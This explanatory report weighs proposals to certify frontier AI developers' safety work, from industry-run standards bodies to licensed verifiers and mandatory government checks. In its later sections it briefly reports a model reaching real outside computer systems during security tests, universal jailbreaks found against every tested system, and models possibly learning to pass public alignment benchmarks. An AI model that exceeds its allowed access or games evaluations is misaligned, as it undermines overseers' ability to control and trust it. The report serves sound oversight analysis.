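# Should there be a body that certifies AI developers' safety and alignment work?

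## What an AI safety certification body is

An AI safety certification body is an outside organisation that would check what AI companies do to keep their models safe and publicly certify those that meet a written standard. It would cover frontier developers, the few companies that train the most capable general-purpose models. Their safety work includes alignment (making a model behave as its developer intends), preventing misuse, protecting the model from theft, and deciding when to release it. People worried about AI have discussed such a body since at least 2018, and as of December 2026 parts of it may be weeks away. Google, OpenAI and Anthropic hope to launch their own standards body by early 2027, according to The Information's *Google, OpenAI and Anthropic AI Safety Group Takes Shape*. Six companies have promised the White House that they will hire external auditors by 31 December,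 as Stan (2026) reports in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*. It is much less clear whether any of this would make AI safer.

### The parts of certification

Certification is a public statement by an outside body that a person, organisation, process or product meets a stated standard. *AI Certification* (Cihon, Kleinaltenkamp and colleagues, 2021) defines it in nearly the same way and names four roles. The applicant asks for the certificate, the assessor inspects the evidence, the certifier decides whether to certify, and the audience relies on the result. For example, a government agency might certify a company's AI system for the benefit of consumers after a consulting firm has assessed it. One organisation can fill two roles, as in self-certification, where the applicant is also the certifier and has an obvious conflict of interest.

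A certification body works from a standard, which is the written set of requirements for a pass. One clause might require a developer to test each new model for its ability to help an amateur build a biological weapon, and to write down in advance which result would stop the release. In the audit, an auditor inspects the evidence by asking for the test records, comparing their dates with the release date, interviewing the staff who ran the tests and perhaps rerunning some of them. The certifier compares the auditor's findings with the clause and decides whether to grant certification, refuse it, or withhold it until the developer fixes certain faults. A developer that passes receives a mark, which can be a logo, a document or an entry in a public register.

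O'Keefe, Leung and Anderljung describe how safety standards usually develop in the United States. Informal networks of safety experts in an industry settle on good practice, a private standards organisation writes some of it down by consensus, and lawmakers may later cite that text in a statute. Private certifiers and auditors can use the same text. One reader of their essay, who had written an earlier report on AI standards, replied that it is hard to influence an industry's leaders through standards, which mostly spread the leaders' good practice to everyone else. This is a problem for a certifier of frontier developers, since nearly all its applicants would be leaders, and they would have to change little to meet a standard based on what they already do.

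A certificate describes a developer at the time of the audit. AI developers change quickly, so the certificate needs an expiry date and a fresh audit before renewal. Cihon and colleagues go further and recommend continuous assessment by independent assessors who gather their own evidence instead of relying on the applicant's documents. The certifier also needs the power to withdraw a certificate, because otherwise a developer could stop doing the work once it was certified.

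Accreditation is the approval of the auditors or certifiers themselves, though news reports tend to conflate it with certification. Google, OpenAI and Anthropic plan a body provisionally named the Standards Authority for Frontier AI. *Google, OpenAI, Anthropic plan a Standards Authority for Frontier AI* (Stan, 2026) lists standards for "certifying outside auditors" among the body's reported tasks, but approving auditors is accreditation. The White House accord provides for audits instead. Under its terms, according to *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (Rugaber, Weissert and Kinnard, 2026), an external auditor assesses whether a company's internal controls work, and a committee of that company's own board evaluates the auditor's reports. This does not yet amount to certification, which requires a public decision.

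### Licences, evaluations, ratings and company frameworks

A licence is permission to operate. The MONITOR Act, a bill Senator Adam Schiff has put before Congress, would create one by requiring developers to get approval before releasing an advanced model, according to *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026). A developer refused a licence cannot release its product, whereas one that fails to get a voluntary certificate still can, though it may lose customers or reputation.

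An evaluation measures something about a model, for example how well it finds security holes in software. Certification also requires a pass mark set beforehand and somebody outside the company to announce whether the developer reached it. The review created by an American executive order of June 2026 falls far short of certification. It lets security agencies look at the most cyber-capable models before release, but Tech Times' *Trump AI Order Creates Voluntary 30-Day Review Window for Frontier Models* (2026) notes that the scheme is voluntary and gives the government no authority to approve or block a launch.

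Anyone, such as an advocacy group, can rate developers on public information without their consent, so a careless company cannot avoid a bad grade by declining to apply. But Cihon and colleagues use the term "Potemkin attributes" for qualities that outsiders cannot identify without inside information, such as how thoroughly a developer tested its system. Much of AI safety work is similarly hidden from outsiders. A certifier can examine it because the applicant grants access, so the certifier depends on the applicant's willingness to keep granting it.

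A company's own safety framework sets out the dangers the company will test for and what it will do about them. The company writes the framework, applies it and judges the outcome. An outside body could adopt such a framework as its standard and audit the company against it. The certificate would then show that the company keeps its promises, though the promises might be weak.

### Certifying people, companies and models

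A professional certificate for a safety researcher fits the definition, because an outside body has stated that a person meets a standard. But the audience learns almost nothing from it about the researcher's employer, since a well-qualified researcher can work for a company that ignores their advice. Methods in AI safety are also still research topics, so Cihon and colleagues expect certificates of knowledge to go out of date quickly unless holders keep retraining, as some lawyers must. They add that moral character is not easy to test. The courses they found also required little. One at Queen's University in Canada lasted two days. Finland's *Elements of AI*, a civics course with more than 500,000 sign-ups, gave a certificate to anyone who completed 90% of the exercises and scored at least 50% on the questions attempted.

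Certification can also cover a company's management system. Familiar examples are certificates for ISO 9001, on quality management, and ISO 14001, on environmental management. The auditor checks whether the company has procedures for finding and correcting problems, and whether staff follow them. A pass is evidence about how the company runs itself, but it does not show that any particular product is good.

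Approval of a single model before release is hard to classify because it can be both certification and a licence. If an outside body judges the model against a written standard and publishes the verdict, the approval is product certification. If the law also forbids release without that verdict, it is a licence as well. The European Union's CE mark, which is compulsory for various products, is both. The MONITOR Act would also combine the two, since Hashim and colleagues note that it relies on independent verification organisations, private bodies that do the checking in the government's place. Ad hoc government orders are not certification, because they give developers no stated standard to meet in advance. For example, a July 2026 article in Lawfare, a publication on law and national security, recounts that when Anthropic released its model Fable 5, the US Commerce Department imposed export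 controls and forced the company to disable it, then lifted the restriction after informal negotiations.

Cihon and colleagues rated the possible targets of AI certification by how feasible a programme would be, how accurately a certificate would describe its holder, and how well the criteria would serve the programme's purpose.

| What is certified, and by whom | Feasibility | Match with the facts | Service to the purpose |
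|---|---|---|---|
| AI systems, by their own developers | High | Low | Medium |
| AI systems, by a third party | Medium | High | Medium |
| Individuals, by a third party | Medium | Low | Low |
| Organisations, by a third party | Medium | High | Medium |

The ratings are the authors' judgements and are only a rough guide. For third-party certification of systems, the table rates the match with the facts "high", while the text rates it "medium". The low ratings for individuals are easier to believe because the reasons given are specific. Organisations rate well because auditors already have methods for inspecting companies, and companies know how to respond to them and, as the authors admit, how to game them.

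This report is mainly about voluntary certification of a developer's safety work. Such certification most resembles a management-system certificate, but it also covers the tests a developer ran on particular models and the decisions it made based on the results.

### Worley's proposal

In February 2018 G Gordon Worley III suggested on LessWrong, an online forum, that the field of AI safety might need a self-regulatory organisation, or SRO. His October 2018 paper, *Avoiding AGI races through self-regulation*, developed the idea. He uses the term SRO for a non-governmental body that companies and individuals in an industry set up to regulate themselves voluntarily, often by shunning outsiders and rewarding members. His examples include TRUSTe, which certified websites' privacy practices, and LEED, a certificate for green buildings. His proposed SRO would cover artificial general intelligence,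 or AGI, which he defined as AI at least as good as humans at all tasks. Some writers use the term SRO more strictly. One in Lawfare reserves it for bodies with statutory authority, compulsory membership and government oversight, and calls anything less voluntary self-regulation.

He gave six reasons in favour:

1. An SRO could certify the safety and alignment efforts of AGI researchers.
2. It could make a race to AGI less likely by getting rivals to coordinate.
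3. It could promote safety in companies and universities while belonging to none of them.
4. It could let safety experts run the industry before less qualified people, or people less concerned with human extinction, took charge.
5. It could act as a clearinghouse for safety research funding.
6. It could make safety a more respectable priority among the researchers who work on making AI more capable.

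And four against:

1. An SRO might harden into a guild and keep out qualified researchers.
2. It could make it look as if more were being done than really was. The paper adds that this would discourage safety research.
3. It could reward the wrong things and leave AI less safe.
4. It might draw money and effort away from technical safety research.

Worley concluded that an SRO would be net positive "so long as it were well managed", focused on safety and responsive to new research. This doesn't follow from the lists, because the items on them aren't weighted. It also assumes that most of the objections are wrong, since they are largely predictions that the body would be badly managed or lose its focus on safety.

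The second version of the paper, from November 2018, is more cautious. Worley argued that SROs succeed when their members fear something worse, usually government regulation, and that nobody was then pressing lawmakers to regulate AGI. He therefore recommended planning for an SRO and waiting for conditions to change. He also conceded that self-regulation in finance was widely thought to have failed the public since the 2008 crisis. He suggested the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists* as a model, which is an odd choice for a certification body because the *Bulletin* is a journal that informs and warns the public and does not certify laboratories. The outside pressure he was waiting for now seems to exist. Hashim and colleagues count three serious bills in Congress that would let the government block dangerous models.

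The proposal's first readers were doubtful. One asked on LessWrong whether an SRO would have made any difference to nuclear weapons research. Worley answered that, as far as he knew, it would not have, because governments built those weapons in a total war, though an SRO might have spread ideas beforehand that led more scientists to hold back. Another reader thought the proposal sounded like the Partnership on AI, an existing industry and civil-society group. A third then asked whether the Partnership did anything besides generate good press for its members. A defender called that uncharitable because the Partnership was still new and a vanity project would hardly have let so many other organisations share the credit.

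A reader on the Effective Altruism Forum asked what would stop one organisation in ten from refusing to join and going ahead without oversight, and doing so faster because it had no rules to follow. This seems to be the most damaging objection. The reply on the forum was that members could share patents and trade secrets with one another, that outsiders might face social or even legal penalties, and that the self-regulatory organisation (SRO) could act as a cartel and lock non-members out of the market, as many professional groups do. That is a fair answer, but it describes the guild that Worley had listed as a danger, so anyone who wants a certificate strong enough to make the last developer join has to accept some of that danger.

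Of the six reasons, this report is concerned with certification, and with coordination between rivals only as far as a certificate could bring it about. The other four support having some kind of industry association, which could pursue those aims without certifying anyone. All four objections apply to a certifier.

### From one line to a general account

Worley mentioned certification in one line of a list. Cihon and colleagues later developed a theory of it, which they took from management research on older schemes. The theory starts from information asymmetry, meaning that the developer knows how good its safety work is, while customers and the public do not. Some qualities, such as whether a system withstands rare attacks, can be judged only from more observations than one customer could make. Others, called Potemkin attributes, cannot be seen from outside however long one watches. A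 certifier can collect the observations and inspect what outsiders cannot see. A developer that expects this inspection has a reason to do better work, because it will get credit for meeting the criteria and be embarrassed if it misses them.

On this account, certification can go wrong in two ways. In "symbol-substance decoupling", a company has the certification mark but doesn't follow the practice it stands for. In "means-ends decoupling", the company meets the standard, but the standard requires the wrong things. Worley's fears about false appearances and wrong incentives fit these two failures fairly well. They need different remedies. Stricter audits catch companies that don't follow the practice, but they don't help when the standard is badly chosen, and can do harm by making developers follow it more closely.

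As evidence for the theory, Cihon and colleagues cite studies of older schemes, which found that ISO 14001 certificates were correlated with real environmental practices, and those practices with better environmental performance. Cleaner firms may simply have been more willing to apply. There was hardly any AI certification to study in 2021. Of the seven programmes and proposals they reviewed, Malta's government scheme had received no applications, the Queen's University course had not yet run, and Australia's proposed "Turing Certification" had no agreed criteria and might never have any.

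Cihon and colleagues advised later schemes to expect the technology to change faster than the standard. An expert body should revise the criteria at regular intervals, and a programme could include a sunset clause, so that it lapses if nobody updates it. They also thought that certifying a finished system might be useless if the AI matches or exceeds human intelligence in many domains, because people may be unable to make the corrections that a certifier calls for. The checking would have to happen earlier, during development, while humans are still in control. They thought certificates for research programmes at that stage might even help rival developers trust one another.

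## Who would run it and with what authority

Worley wanted the AI industry to run its own certifier and left most of the details for later. Others have since filled in those details in quite different ways. As of December 2026, there are four main designs: a body that the developers run themselves, an industry body that a government agency supervises, private certifiers that compete for customers under government licences, and compulsory checks backed by the government's own power. People who support one design often support another. OpenAI, for example, is helping to set up the developers' own body and has also backed a bill that would create licensed certifiers.

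### A body run by the developers

In mid-September 2026 OpenAI confirmed that it was working with Anthropic and Google on a standards body, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are working to create an AI standards body* (2026). Nine days later The Information reported that the three companies would go ahead without government oversight.

The Standards Authority for Frontier AI would have four main jobs, according to 李 in *报道：谷歌、OpenAI和Anthropic推进成立AI安全组织，最早今年年底启动*. It would support outside testing of models before release, write rules on how developers report safety and security incidents, define what they must do to keep the voluntary safety promises they have made, and set up a system for approving auditors. The working group has not decided whether the authority should test models itself. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), an office of the US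 Commerce Department, already does some of this testing, but some members of the group doubt it has the resources to keep up.

As described, the authority would accredit auditors but not announce which developers passed. A developer could presumably still advertise that an accredited auditor had checked it against the authority's standard, and customers might treat that much like a certificate.

It is also unclear who would have to join. 李 writes that Meta and many open-source developers would probably escape the first round of assessments, though the standards could apply to them later if their models became capable enough. The authority would set the benchmarks used to determine which models need assessing, which worries competitors who would not help write them. The working group has discussed possible leaders from both political parties, including Sriram Krishnan, a former AI adviser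 to President Trump, and Arati Prabhakar, who directed the White House science office under President Biden. Possible scientific advisers include Beth Barnes, who founded the evaluation group METR. Nobody had yet approached some of the people under discussion.

All three companies published frameworks for federal oversight of AI in June 2026. Thomas (2026), in *Designing a FINRA for Frontier AI*, recounts a July Bloomberg report that Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent had helped draw up a plan for a frontier AI regulator that would report to the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the federal agency that oversees financial markets. The White House drafted an executive order for a public-private body. 李 says the effort stalled after Meta's Mark Zuckerberg and Nvidia's Jensen Huang publicly opposed it, and Gold (2026), in *Top AI companies have discussed creating their own standards body*,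 reports that Zuckerberg advised Trump against the idea. Stan says the draft order failed to win enough support inside the administration, which is compatible with 李's account. The White House then told the three companies to agree on standards among themselves before the government did anything more. The lack of a supervisor therefore seems to result more from politics in Washington than from a belief that a supervisor would do harm.

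The best argument for a developer-run body is that it can start soon, without waiting for Congress to pass a statute. Its staff could come from the companies that know most about how these models fail and how tests miss the failures. Even a weak body might catch problems that would be missed while waiting for a stronger one that may never be created. Its standards could also gain legal force later if lawmakers cite them in a statute.

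Stan notes that the authority's enforcement powers have not been set out, so it is unclear what it could do to a member that failed. Without a law behind it, its harshest penalty would probably be expulsion, and an expelled developer could go on releasing models. Google, OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft had already founded an industry group with similar aims, the Frontier Model Forum. One person who had worked with the Forum told The Information that companies and policymakers sometimes respond to worries about risk by creating a new organisation, which may not solve the problem. The new authority would have to do something the Forum could not. Direct testing is the obvious candidate, but the working group hasn't agreed on it.

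Elon Musk has proposed that OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and several leading Chinese companies test one another's models before release, without a central body, according to Rubio-Licht (2026), in *What AI labs' safety pledges still don't solve*. Rivals have the skill and the motive to find faults in each other's models, but they also have a motive to exaggerate them. Developers would also have to show unreleased models to their competitors.

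### The White House commitments

Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX signed an accord at the White House in September 2026. It is another form of self-regulation, with more members and fewer duties. The chief executives of Meta and Nvidia had opposed a public-private regulator.

Duball reports in *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments* that the accord came with no enforcement mechanism, so it is easy to see why the developers could accept it. Trump himself called it "morally binding". Zuckerberg told reporters that it was a start and that the companies would do more.

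The accord had no deadlines until 3 December, when the companies met the administration's AI task force. By 31 December, according to Stan, each company is to form an internal team to monitor model safety, hire an external auditor and announce a timetable for technical safety controls. By 31 January 2027, each is to have minimum internal standards for those controls, and will "aim" to have an independent committee of its board meet to review compliance. The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* quotes the White House as saying the controls should monitor whether models are aligned in critical areas and keep them from getting into computer systems in unexpected ways.

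These dates are in an odd order, because a company must hire its auditor a month before it needs to have the standards that the auditor would check. Each company also writes its own standards, so six auditors could check six different things, and each company chooses its own auditor, which creates a conflict of interest. The Standards Authority could help by writing one standard for everybody and approving the auditors. But unless it opens within weeks, the companies will already have hired their auditors. The auditors also have no deadline for finishing.

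Still, if the companies keep to the accord, all six will have an outside auditor only about three months after signing. That includes Meta, which the Standards Authority would not cover at first.

### An industry body under government supervision

FINRA, the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority, is a private organisation that writes and enforces rules for American brokerage firms. Brokers must belong to it, and the industry funds it. The SEC supervises FINRA and can delete or rewrite its rules. Congress has set up similar bodies for futures trading, the electricity grid and horse racing.

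The three AI companies say they based the Standards Authority on FINRA. But unlike FINRA, the Authority would have no agency supervising it, and without a statute it couldn't make anyone join.

In a June 2026 white paper, Google proposed a body with FINRA's structure and called it a "FARO". In July, Demis Hassabis, the chief executive of Google DeepMind, published a personal essay calling for an American body to test the most powerful AI systems before release. He wrote that it would need substantial money, mostly from industry, to hire excellent technical staff and pay for the computing that large-scale tests require. He told Axios that he wanted it running before the end of the year.

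Thomas, who had proposed a FINRA for AI in April, complains that these plans leave out institutional details, such as who would check compliance and what would happen when a developer disputed a finding. His own design covers these, and it is the most complete one for a supervised body.

Membership would be compulsory for any company with a model trained using at least 10²⁶ operations, a threshold that only a handful of models now pass. The amount of computing used in training is not a direct measure of what a model can do, so Thomas wants to replace the threshold eventually with a test of capability. The supervising agency would control the threshold, because existing members would have an interest in setting it to suit themselves.

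Independent governors would outnumber industry governors on the board by two or three. FINRA's board currently has 12 public governors and 10 from industry. The developers would elect their governors together instead of getting a seat each, which would make it harder for one company to push through rules that mainly hurt its rivals. A candidate for an independent seat would need the support of a majority of both the industry governors and the sitting independents. This would produce governors whom the industry respects, as Thomas wants, but it would also let the companies veto the people who are supposed to be able to outvote them.

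The body's technical staff would draft the rules and its board would approve them. The rules would take effect only after the supervisor also approved them, because American constitutional doctrine does not let a private body make binding rules on its own. Thomas expects such a body to write one acceptable set of rules and then stop, so he wants the supervisor to be able to demand a rule on a given subject by a deadline, and to impose its own if the body's response is inadequate. The electricity grid's regulator can demand a rule but can't impose consequences for a poor response, while the SEC can rewrite the rules of the bodies it supervises. Thomas would give the supervisor both powers, but limit its edits to the subjects that the statute assigns to the body.

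A new model would have to pass a set of safety tests before anyone could use it, including the developer's own staff. A separate enforcement staff would audit the developer's practices, from the choice of training data to monitoring after release. If they found a violation and the developer disagreed, the two sides would first try to settle on a remedy. If that failed, there would be a formal ruling, which the developer could appeal to the board, then to the supervisor and finally to a federal court. The body could order extra tests or closer monitoring, while the supervisor would decide whether to suspend a released model or impose a large fine.

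The body would be funded by a levy on companies that sell computing power, within limits set by statute. These companies would pass the cost on to their customers, so no single developer could threaten to stop paying. The levy would have to cover high salaries, since Thomas estimates that a good AI engineer costs about $1 million a year.

Foreign companies would have to obey the rules but could not vote on them. Cloud companies could offer a closed foreign model in the United States only if the body had certified the American version. Open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, are harder to control because their developers have no reason to cooperate. Thomas proposes that the supervisor keep a register of models that have passed publicly funded tests, and that anyone deploying one be required to attest that they have not weakened its safeguards. He admits that a determined user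 could still obtain an unapproved model. Google's white paper suggests a longer-term answer, in which each country tests its own companies' models and accepts other countries' approvals.

Thomas favors a supervised private non-profit over a government regulator. He argues that Congress has repeatedly given supervised industry bodies advantages such as high pay, industry funding and faster rule-making, but has never given them to a direct regulator, though he concedes that it could. He adds that the president can now dismiss the heads of independent agencies at will, whereas nobody in government could dismiss the board of a private non-profit.

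The first half of that reply is strong, but the second is weaker because the president would still control the supervisor, and the supervisor could veto new board members. An administration that disliked the board could reject every independent candidate until it got ones it liked. Staggered terms of more than four years would slow this but not prevent it.

Thomas is probably also too confident about enforcement. He argues that members will want strict checks on their rivals, since some developer always gains when the body enforces a particular rule. That may be right in an industry with thousands of firms, but when there are only a handful, each developer knows that it will be the next to face inspection, and they may all prefer to go easy on one another. Enforcement therefore seems to depend mostly on his backstop, a supervisor that can enforce the rules itself and punish the body for neglect.

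The full design needs an act of Congress. Thomas suggests that, in the meantime, the president could use the Defense Production Act to sponsor a voluntary agreement among developers and exempt it from antitrust law. The government could then make compliance a condition of federal contracts. But the administration has let one FINRA-style plan stall, and this design is still mainly a proposal.

### Competing licensed certifiers

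A single industry body has no competitors. *Regulatory Markets* (2023), by the legal scholar Gillian Hadfield and Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark, proposes competing private regulators instead. The government would decide what results it wants, license private regulators that show they can deliver them, and require each AI company to buy the services of one. The regulators would compete to find cheaper or better ways to reach the government's target. The government would check their results and revoke the licences of those that fall short.

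The advantage of private regulators is that officials would not need to know how to test an AI model. For self-driving cars, officials could set a maximum accident rate and let the private regulators decide whether to inspect the software, monitor the cars or do something else. A regulator with a better method could sell it without waiting for legislators to amend a statute.

Judging regulators by outcomes works much less well for disasters that have never happened. There is no annual rate of AI-caused pandemics, for example, that the government could use to tell a good regulator from a bad one. It would have to judge regulators by their methods, near misses or less serious incidents, and doing that well would require much of the expertise that the scheme was supposed to make unnecessary. Developers may also shop around for a lenient regulator.

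*A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (2025), by the policy writer Dean Ball, proposes a voluntary scheme in which private bodies authorised by government would certify AI developers. Certified developers would be protected from lawsuits over harm caused by customers who misused their models. This would give companies a reason to join, but it could leave victims worse off if certified developers weren't much safer. California's SB 813, a 2025 bill, took the same approach by giving certified developers an advantage in court. Connecticut has been more cautious, opting for a pilot.

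The most developed federal version is the FRONTIER Act. Jay Obernolte (Republican) and Lori Trahan (Democrat) introduced it in the House of Representatives on 23 July 2026, and LegiScan's *US HB9925* (2026) lists four more sponsors from the two parties. The July text defines a frontier model as one trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, and the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) notes that the count includes later substantial modifications. This prevents a developer from avoiding the definition by training a model to just under the threshold and then improving it.

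The July bill sensibly divides the checking between two bodies. According to the Foundation for American Innovation, a think tank that favours the bill, a licensed independent verification organisation (IVO) would judge whether a very large developer's safety framework was good enough to reduce catastrophic risk if followed. A third-party auditor would then certify that the developer followed it. Together, these checks cover both kinds of decoupling that Cihon and colleagues described, because the auditor can catch a company that ignores its own rules and the IVO can object if the rules are too weak.

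But the standard is very general. Fathom, which campaigns for independent verification, describes it as "adequate mitigation of catastrophic risk". According to PolicyRisk's *HR9925*, a summary of the July bill, a catastrophic risk is one that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause more than $1 billion in property damage. The developer writes the framework, the IVO decides whether it is adequate, and the Commerce Department sets the criteria for licensing IVOs. Those criteria would be the most important part of the system. Fathom praises the government's power to revoke a licence when an IVO's work fails "in the field", but by then a catastrophe could already have happened.

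*The FRONTIER Act barely creates its implementing office*, a LessWrong post, explains that the July bill would let the Commerce Secretary issue emergency orders to suspend or restrict a model, including one that a company used only internally. According to the post, the bill would also have stopped states from passing new laws on transparency, audits and incident reports for frontier developers.

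Trahan has since revised the bill. Hashim and colleagues report that, as of early December, it no longer overrides stronger state laws but still relies on IVOs. They call it the least prescriptive of the three serious bills in Congress because it contains no binding federal safety standards. Obernolte has not formally joined the new version, though Trahan says they are still talking. In September, OpenAI endorsed the original, bipartisan version of the FRONTIER Act.

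### Mandatory checks backed by government

Aviation offers a stricter model. A manufacturer may not put a new airliner into service until the Federal Aviation Administration has certified that the design meets published safety standards. In June 2026 Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, called for AI certification along these lines. By September he was also asking companies to give outside teams "employee-like access" so that the teams could verify whether a developer kept to its safety commitments. Companies could do this without a law.

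Among the bills in Congress, the SAFE AI Act, still a discussion draft, comes closest to the aviation model. Hashim and colleagues consider it the strongest of the three. It would place government evaluators inside AI companies to test models before customers or the company's own staff used them. Models would have to meet government safety standards, and the Commerce Secretary could block the release of any model that seemed unacceptably dangerous. CAISI could also limit how fast a developer's models gained capabilities and require the developer to keep humans meaningfully in charge of AI research. Developers would be liable when their models took unintended actions that harmed other people.

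The MONITOR Act borrows its inspectors, the IVOs, from the licensed-certifier design and its penalty, a refused release, from the aviation model.

Illinois already has a law that will require large frontier developers to undergo annual independent audits from 2028. The law firm Morrison Foerster calls it the first such state law. Although mandatory, these audits are weaker than certification on the aviation model, in which a company has to wait for approval.

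Compulsory checks would prevent a careless developer from opting out. A government can also fail a company when a body that depends on its members' goodwill might hesitate. Among the other options, only a supervised industry body backed by statute would give the checker a lasting right to stop a release against the developer's will.

One drawback is delay. Most of the SAFE AI Act's measures would take effect 18 months after it became law, which Hashim and colleagues call "a very, very long wait" given the pace of AI, although the Commerce Secretary would get emergency powers almost at once. If the doubts about CAISI's resources are right, the government would also need many more good evaluators than it has. Its judgement can also be political. Thomas's worry about presidential control is stronger here, because no private board would stand between the president and the decision to block a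 model.

Federal review of new AI models is voluntary for now, under the executive order Trump signed in June 2026. The order also tells federal agencies to develop benchmarks for models' hacking abilities (Michigan Public, *Trump signs AI safety order seeking voluntary review of new models*, 2026). A later certifier could use these benchmarks, since it will need tests that the developers didn't write. A compulsory federal scheme looks unlikely soon. Duball reports that Trump still opposes federal AI legislation, and he could veto any of the bills the new Congress passes.

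### The designs compared

| Scheme | Who writes the standard | Who checks | Is joining optional? | What follows failure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standards Authority for Frontier AI, as reported | The authority | Auditors it approves; perhaps the authority itself | Undecided, but no law compels it | Not set out |
| White House accord | Each company, for itself | An auditor the company hires, then a committee of its board | Yes | Nothing specified |
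| Supervised industry body, in Thomas's design | The body's staff and board, with the supervisor's approval | The body's enforcement staff | No | A remedy or extra tests; in serious cases, fines or suspension of the model |
| Regulatory markets | Government sets the results, private regulators the methods | A licensed private regulator | No, but the company chooses its regulator | Penalties for the company; a regulator that falls short loses its licence |
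| Ball's opt-in scheme | Authorised private bodies | The same bodies | Yes | No certificate, so no protection from lawsuits |
| FRONTIER Act, July version | The developer writes a framework, which an IVO must find adequate | An IVO and a separate auditor | No | Emergency orders if a model poses an imminent catastrophic risk |
| SAFE AI Act | Government | Government evaluators inside the company | No | Government can block release |

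The schemes differ most in the last column. Miranda Bogen of the Center for Democracy and Technology, a digital-rights group, told Rubio-Licht that outside testers cannot change how companies behave without other tools. She wants agreed ways of measuring risk, channels for telling outsiders about failed checks, and a duty to fix the problems the checks find. The White House accord has none of these. The Standards Authority could supply the first two by itself, but a duty to fix problems would have little effect if the developer could resign from the body that imposes it.

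A law is the surest way to give a certifier this kind of leverage, but there are others. The government could refuse to buy AI from companies that fail certification, as Thomas suggests, and that needs no new statute. Protection from lawsuits would give developers a reason to get a certificate and keep it. But a company that sells little to the government and isn't much afraid of being sued could ignore both incentives.

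A compulsory scheme can still be lenient. Under the July version of the FRONTIER Act, a developer could not avoid the checks, but it would write its own framework, and an IVO would decide whether the framework was adequate. A voluntary body with a demanding standard might do more for safety than a compulsory one with a vague standard, at least among developers that joined. So it's a mistake to rank these designs only by how much force the government puts behind them.

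They could also follow one another. The Standards Authority might write the first standard and approve the first auditors, and Congress might later adopt both and make them compulsory. Thomas sees this as a reason to start now, because developers that join early would help to set norms that are likely to last once the law recognises them. Everybody else therefore has a reason to care who writes the first standard. If three developers write it in early 2027, a later supervisor or licensed certifier may spend years inspecting those companies against a standard they wrote themselves.

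## What a certificate could truthfully say

Each of these designs needs a standard, and a clause in a standard is only useful if an auditor can find out whether a developer meets it. Some clauses are easy to check, and for others nobody yet knows how. A certifier could make roughly four claims about a developer, from weakest to strongest:

1. The developer has a documented safety process.
2. It follows that process.
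3. Its safeguards pass set tests.
4. Its models are unlikely to cause a catastrophe.

A developer can satisfy one claim and fail the next, for example by putting excellent safeguards on a model whose main danger they don't address. The public presumably cares most about the fourth claim, which auditors are least able to check.

### Documented processes

An auditor can check the first claim by reading the company's policies and interviewing a few managers. The best-known standard of this kind for AI is ISO/IEC 42001, published in December 2023. It requires a company to adopt an AI policy, assign responsibility for it, assess the risks and effects of its AI systems, choose controls, audit itself and correct the faults it finds.

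Several AI companies hold ISO 42001 certificates. Amazon Web Services announced one in November 2024 for four services, including Bedrock, which its customers use to access AI models. Anthropic announced in January 2025 that the audit firm Schellman had certified its management system.

An ISO 42001 audit goes a little beyond the first claim, because the auditor also samples records to see whether the system operates in practice. But the standard leaves most of the content to the company. It doesn't specify how dangerous a model must be before a developer has to hold it back, or what share of attacks a filter must stop. Two developers with very different tolerance for risk could therefore both pass. Like other management-system certificates, Anthropic's is evidence about how the company runs itself, not about whether its model Claude would help someone build a weapon. The certificate still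 has some value, because a company that can't find its own test records probably isn't testing well.

### Processes that staff follow

To check the second claim, the auditor needs logs, configuration records and interviews with the people who do the work, and must choose the samples rather than accept the company's selection. Otherwise the auditor could miss a gap like the one in Anthropic's filters against biological weapons. Anthropic first deployed models with these filters in May 2025, but the filters did not run on its contractors' chats until April 2026, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*. Anthropic disclosed the gap itself in an August 2026 risk report.

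Anthropic had held its ISO certificate for four months when the gap opened. The gap doesn't make the certificate false, since ISO 42001 doesn't require any particular filter to cover every use of a model. An auditor who tried only the public product would probably have found the filters working and missed the gap. To catch it, the auditor would have had to get a list of every route people used to reach the models and check the filters on each one.

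Such lists are hard to get right even for a company that is trying. In July 2026, after searching about 141,000 transcripts, Anthropic reported three incidents in which Claude had got into real outside computer systems during security tests. Claude's instructions described a simulation with no internet access, but a configuration error had left it connected to the open internet. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) reports that the search missed a set of transcripts containing a fourth incident. Staff came across the set in August while assembling material for METR. Anthropic then searched about 481 million transcripts, used Claude to review the 9.2 million that a first scan had flagged, and found no further cases as serious.

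An auditor who had checked only the original 141,000 transcripts might have confirmed that there were three incidents. But having to prepare evidence for an outsider exposed the mistake, which is a good argument for audits even if the auditor isn't especially clever.

### Safeguards that pass a test

The third claim needs a test that the certifier has fixed beforehand, access to the same safeguards that customers encounter, and people who are good at breaking them. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government research organisation, has done this kind of testing for years. Among other things, it measures how long its experts take to find a "universal jailbreak", a general way around a model's safety rules. According to the UK government's *Inaugural report pioneered by AI Security Institute gives clearest picture yet*, this time rose from minutes to several hours between two generations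 of models, a roughly 40-fold improvement. AISI could still get past the safeguards of every system it tested.

A certifier could truthfully state that a skilled team needed several hours to break a safeguard. It could also set a pass mark, such as ten hours. But nobody knows how many hours would protect the public from an attacker who has months, and a method that took ten hours to discover may take minutes to copy. The claim "protected against misuse" would therefore be too strong for any system that AISI tested.

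If the test is public, developers can also train for it. In Anthropic's *Automated researchers can reliably mitigate alignment failures* (2026), Claude trained models, without human direction, to do better on public benchmarks for ten kinds of alignment failure, such as deception. Anthropic reports that Claude raised the scores in all ten without making the models less capable. The models may have improved, but a certifier who relied on the same benchmarks would struggle to tell a better-behaved model from one that had only learned to pass them. Anthropic itself admits that measuring the success of alignment research is "enormously challenging". *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) recommends that auditors choose their own measures and protect them against gaming. A certifier would probably have to keep some tests secret and replace them often.

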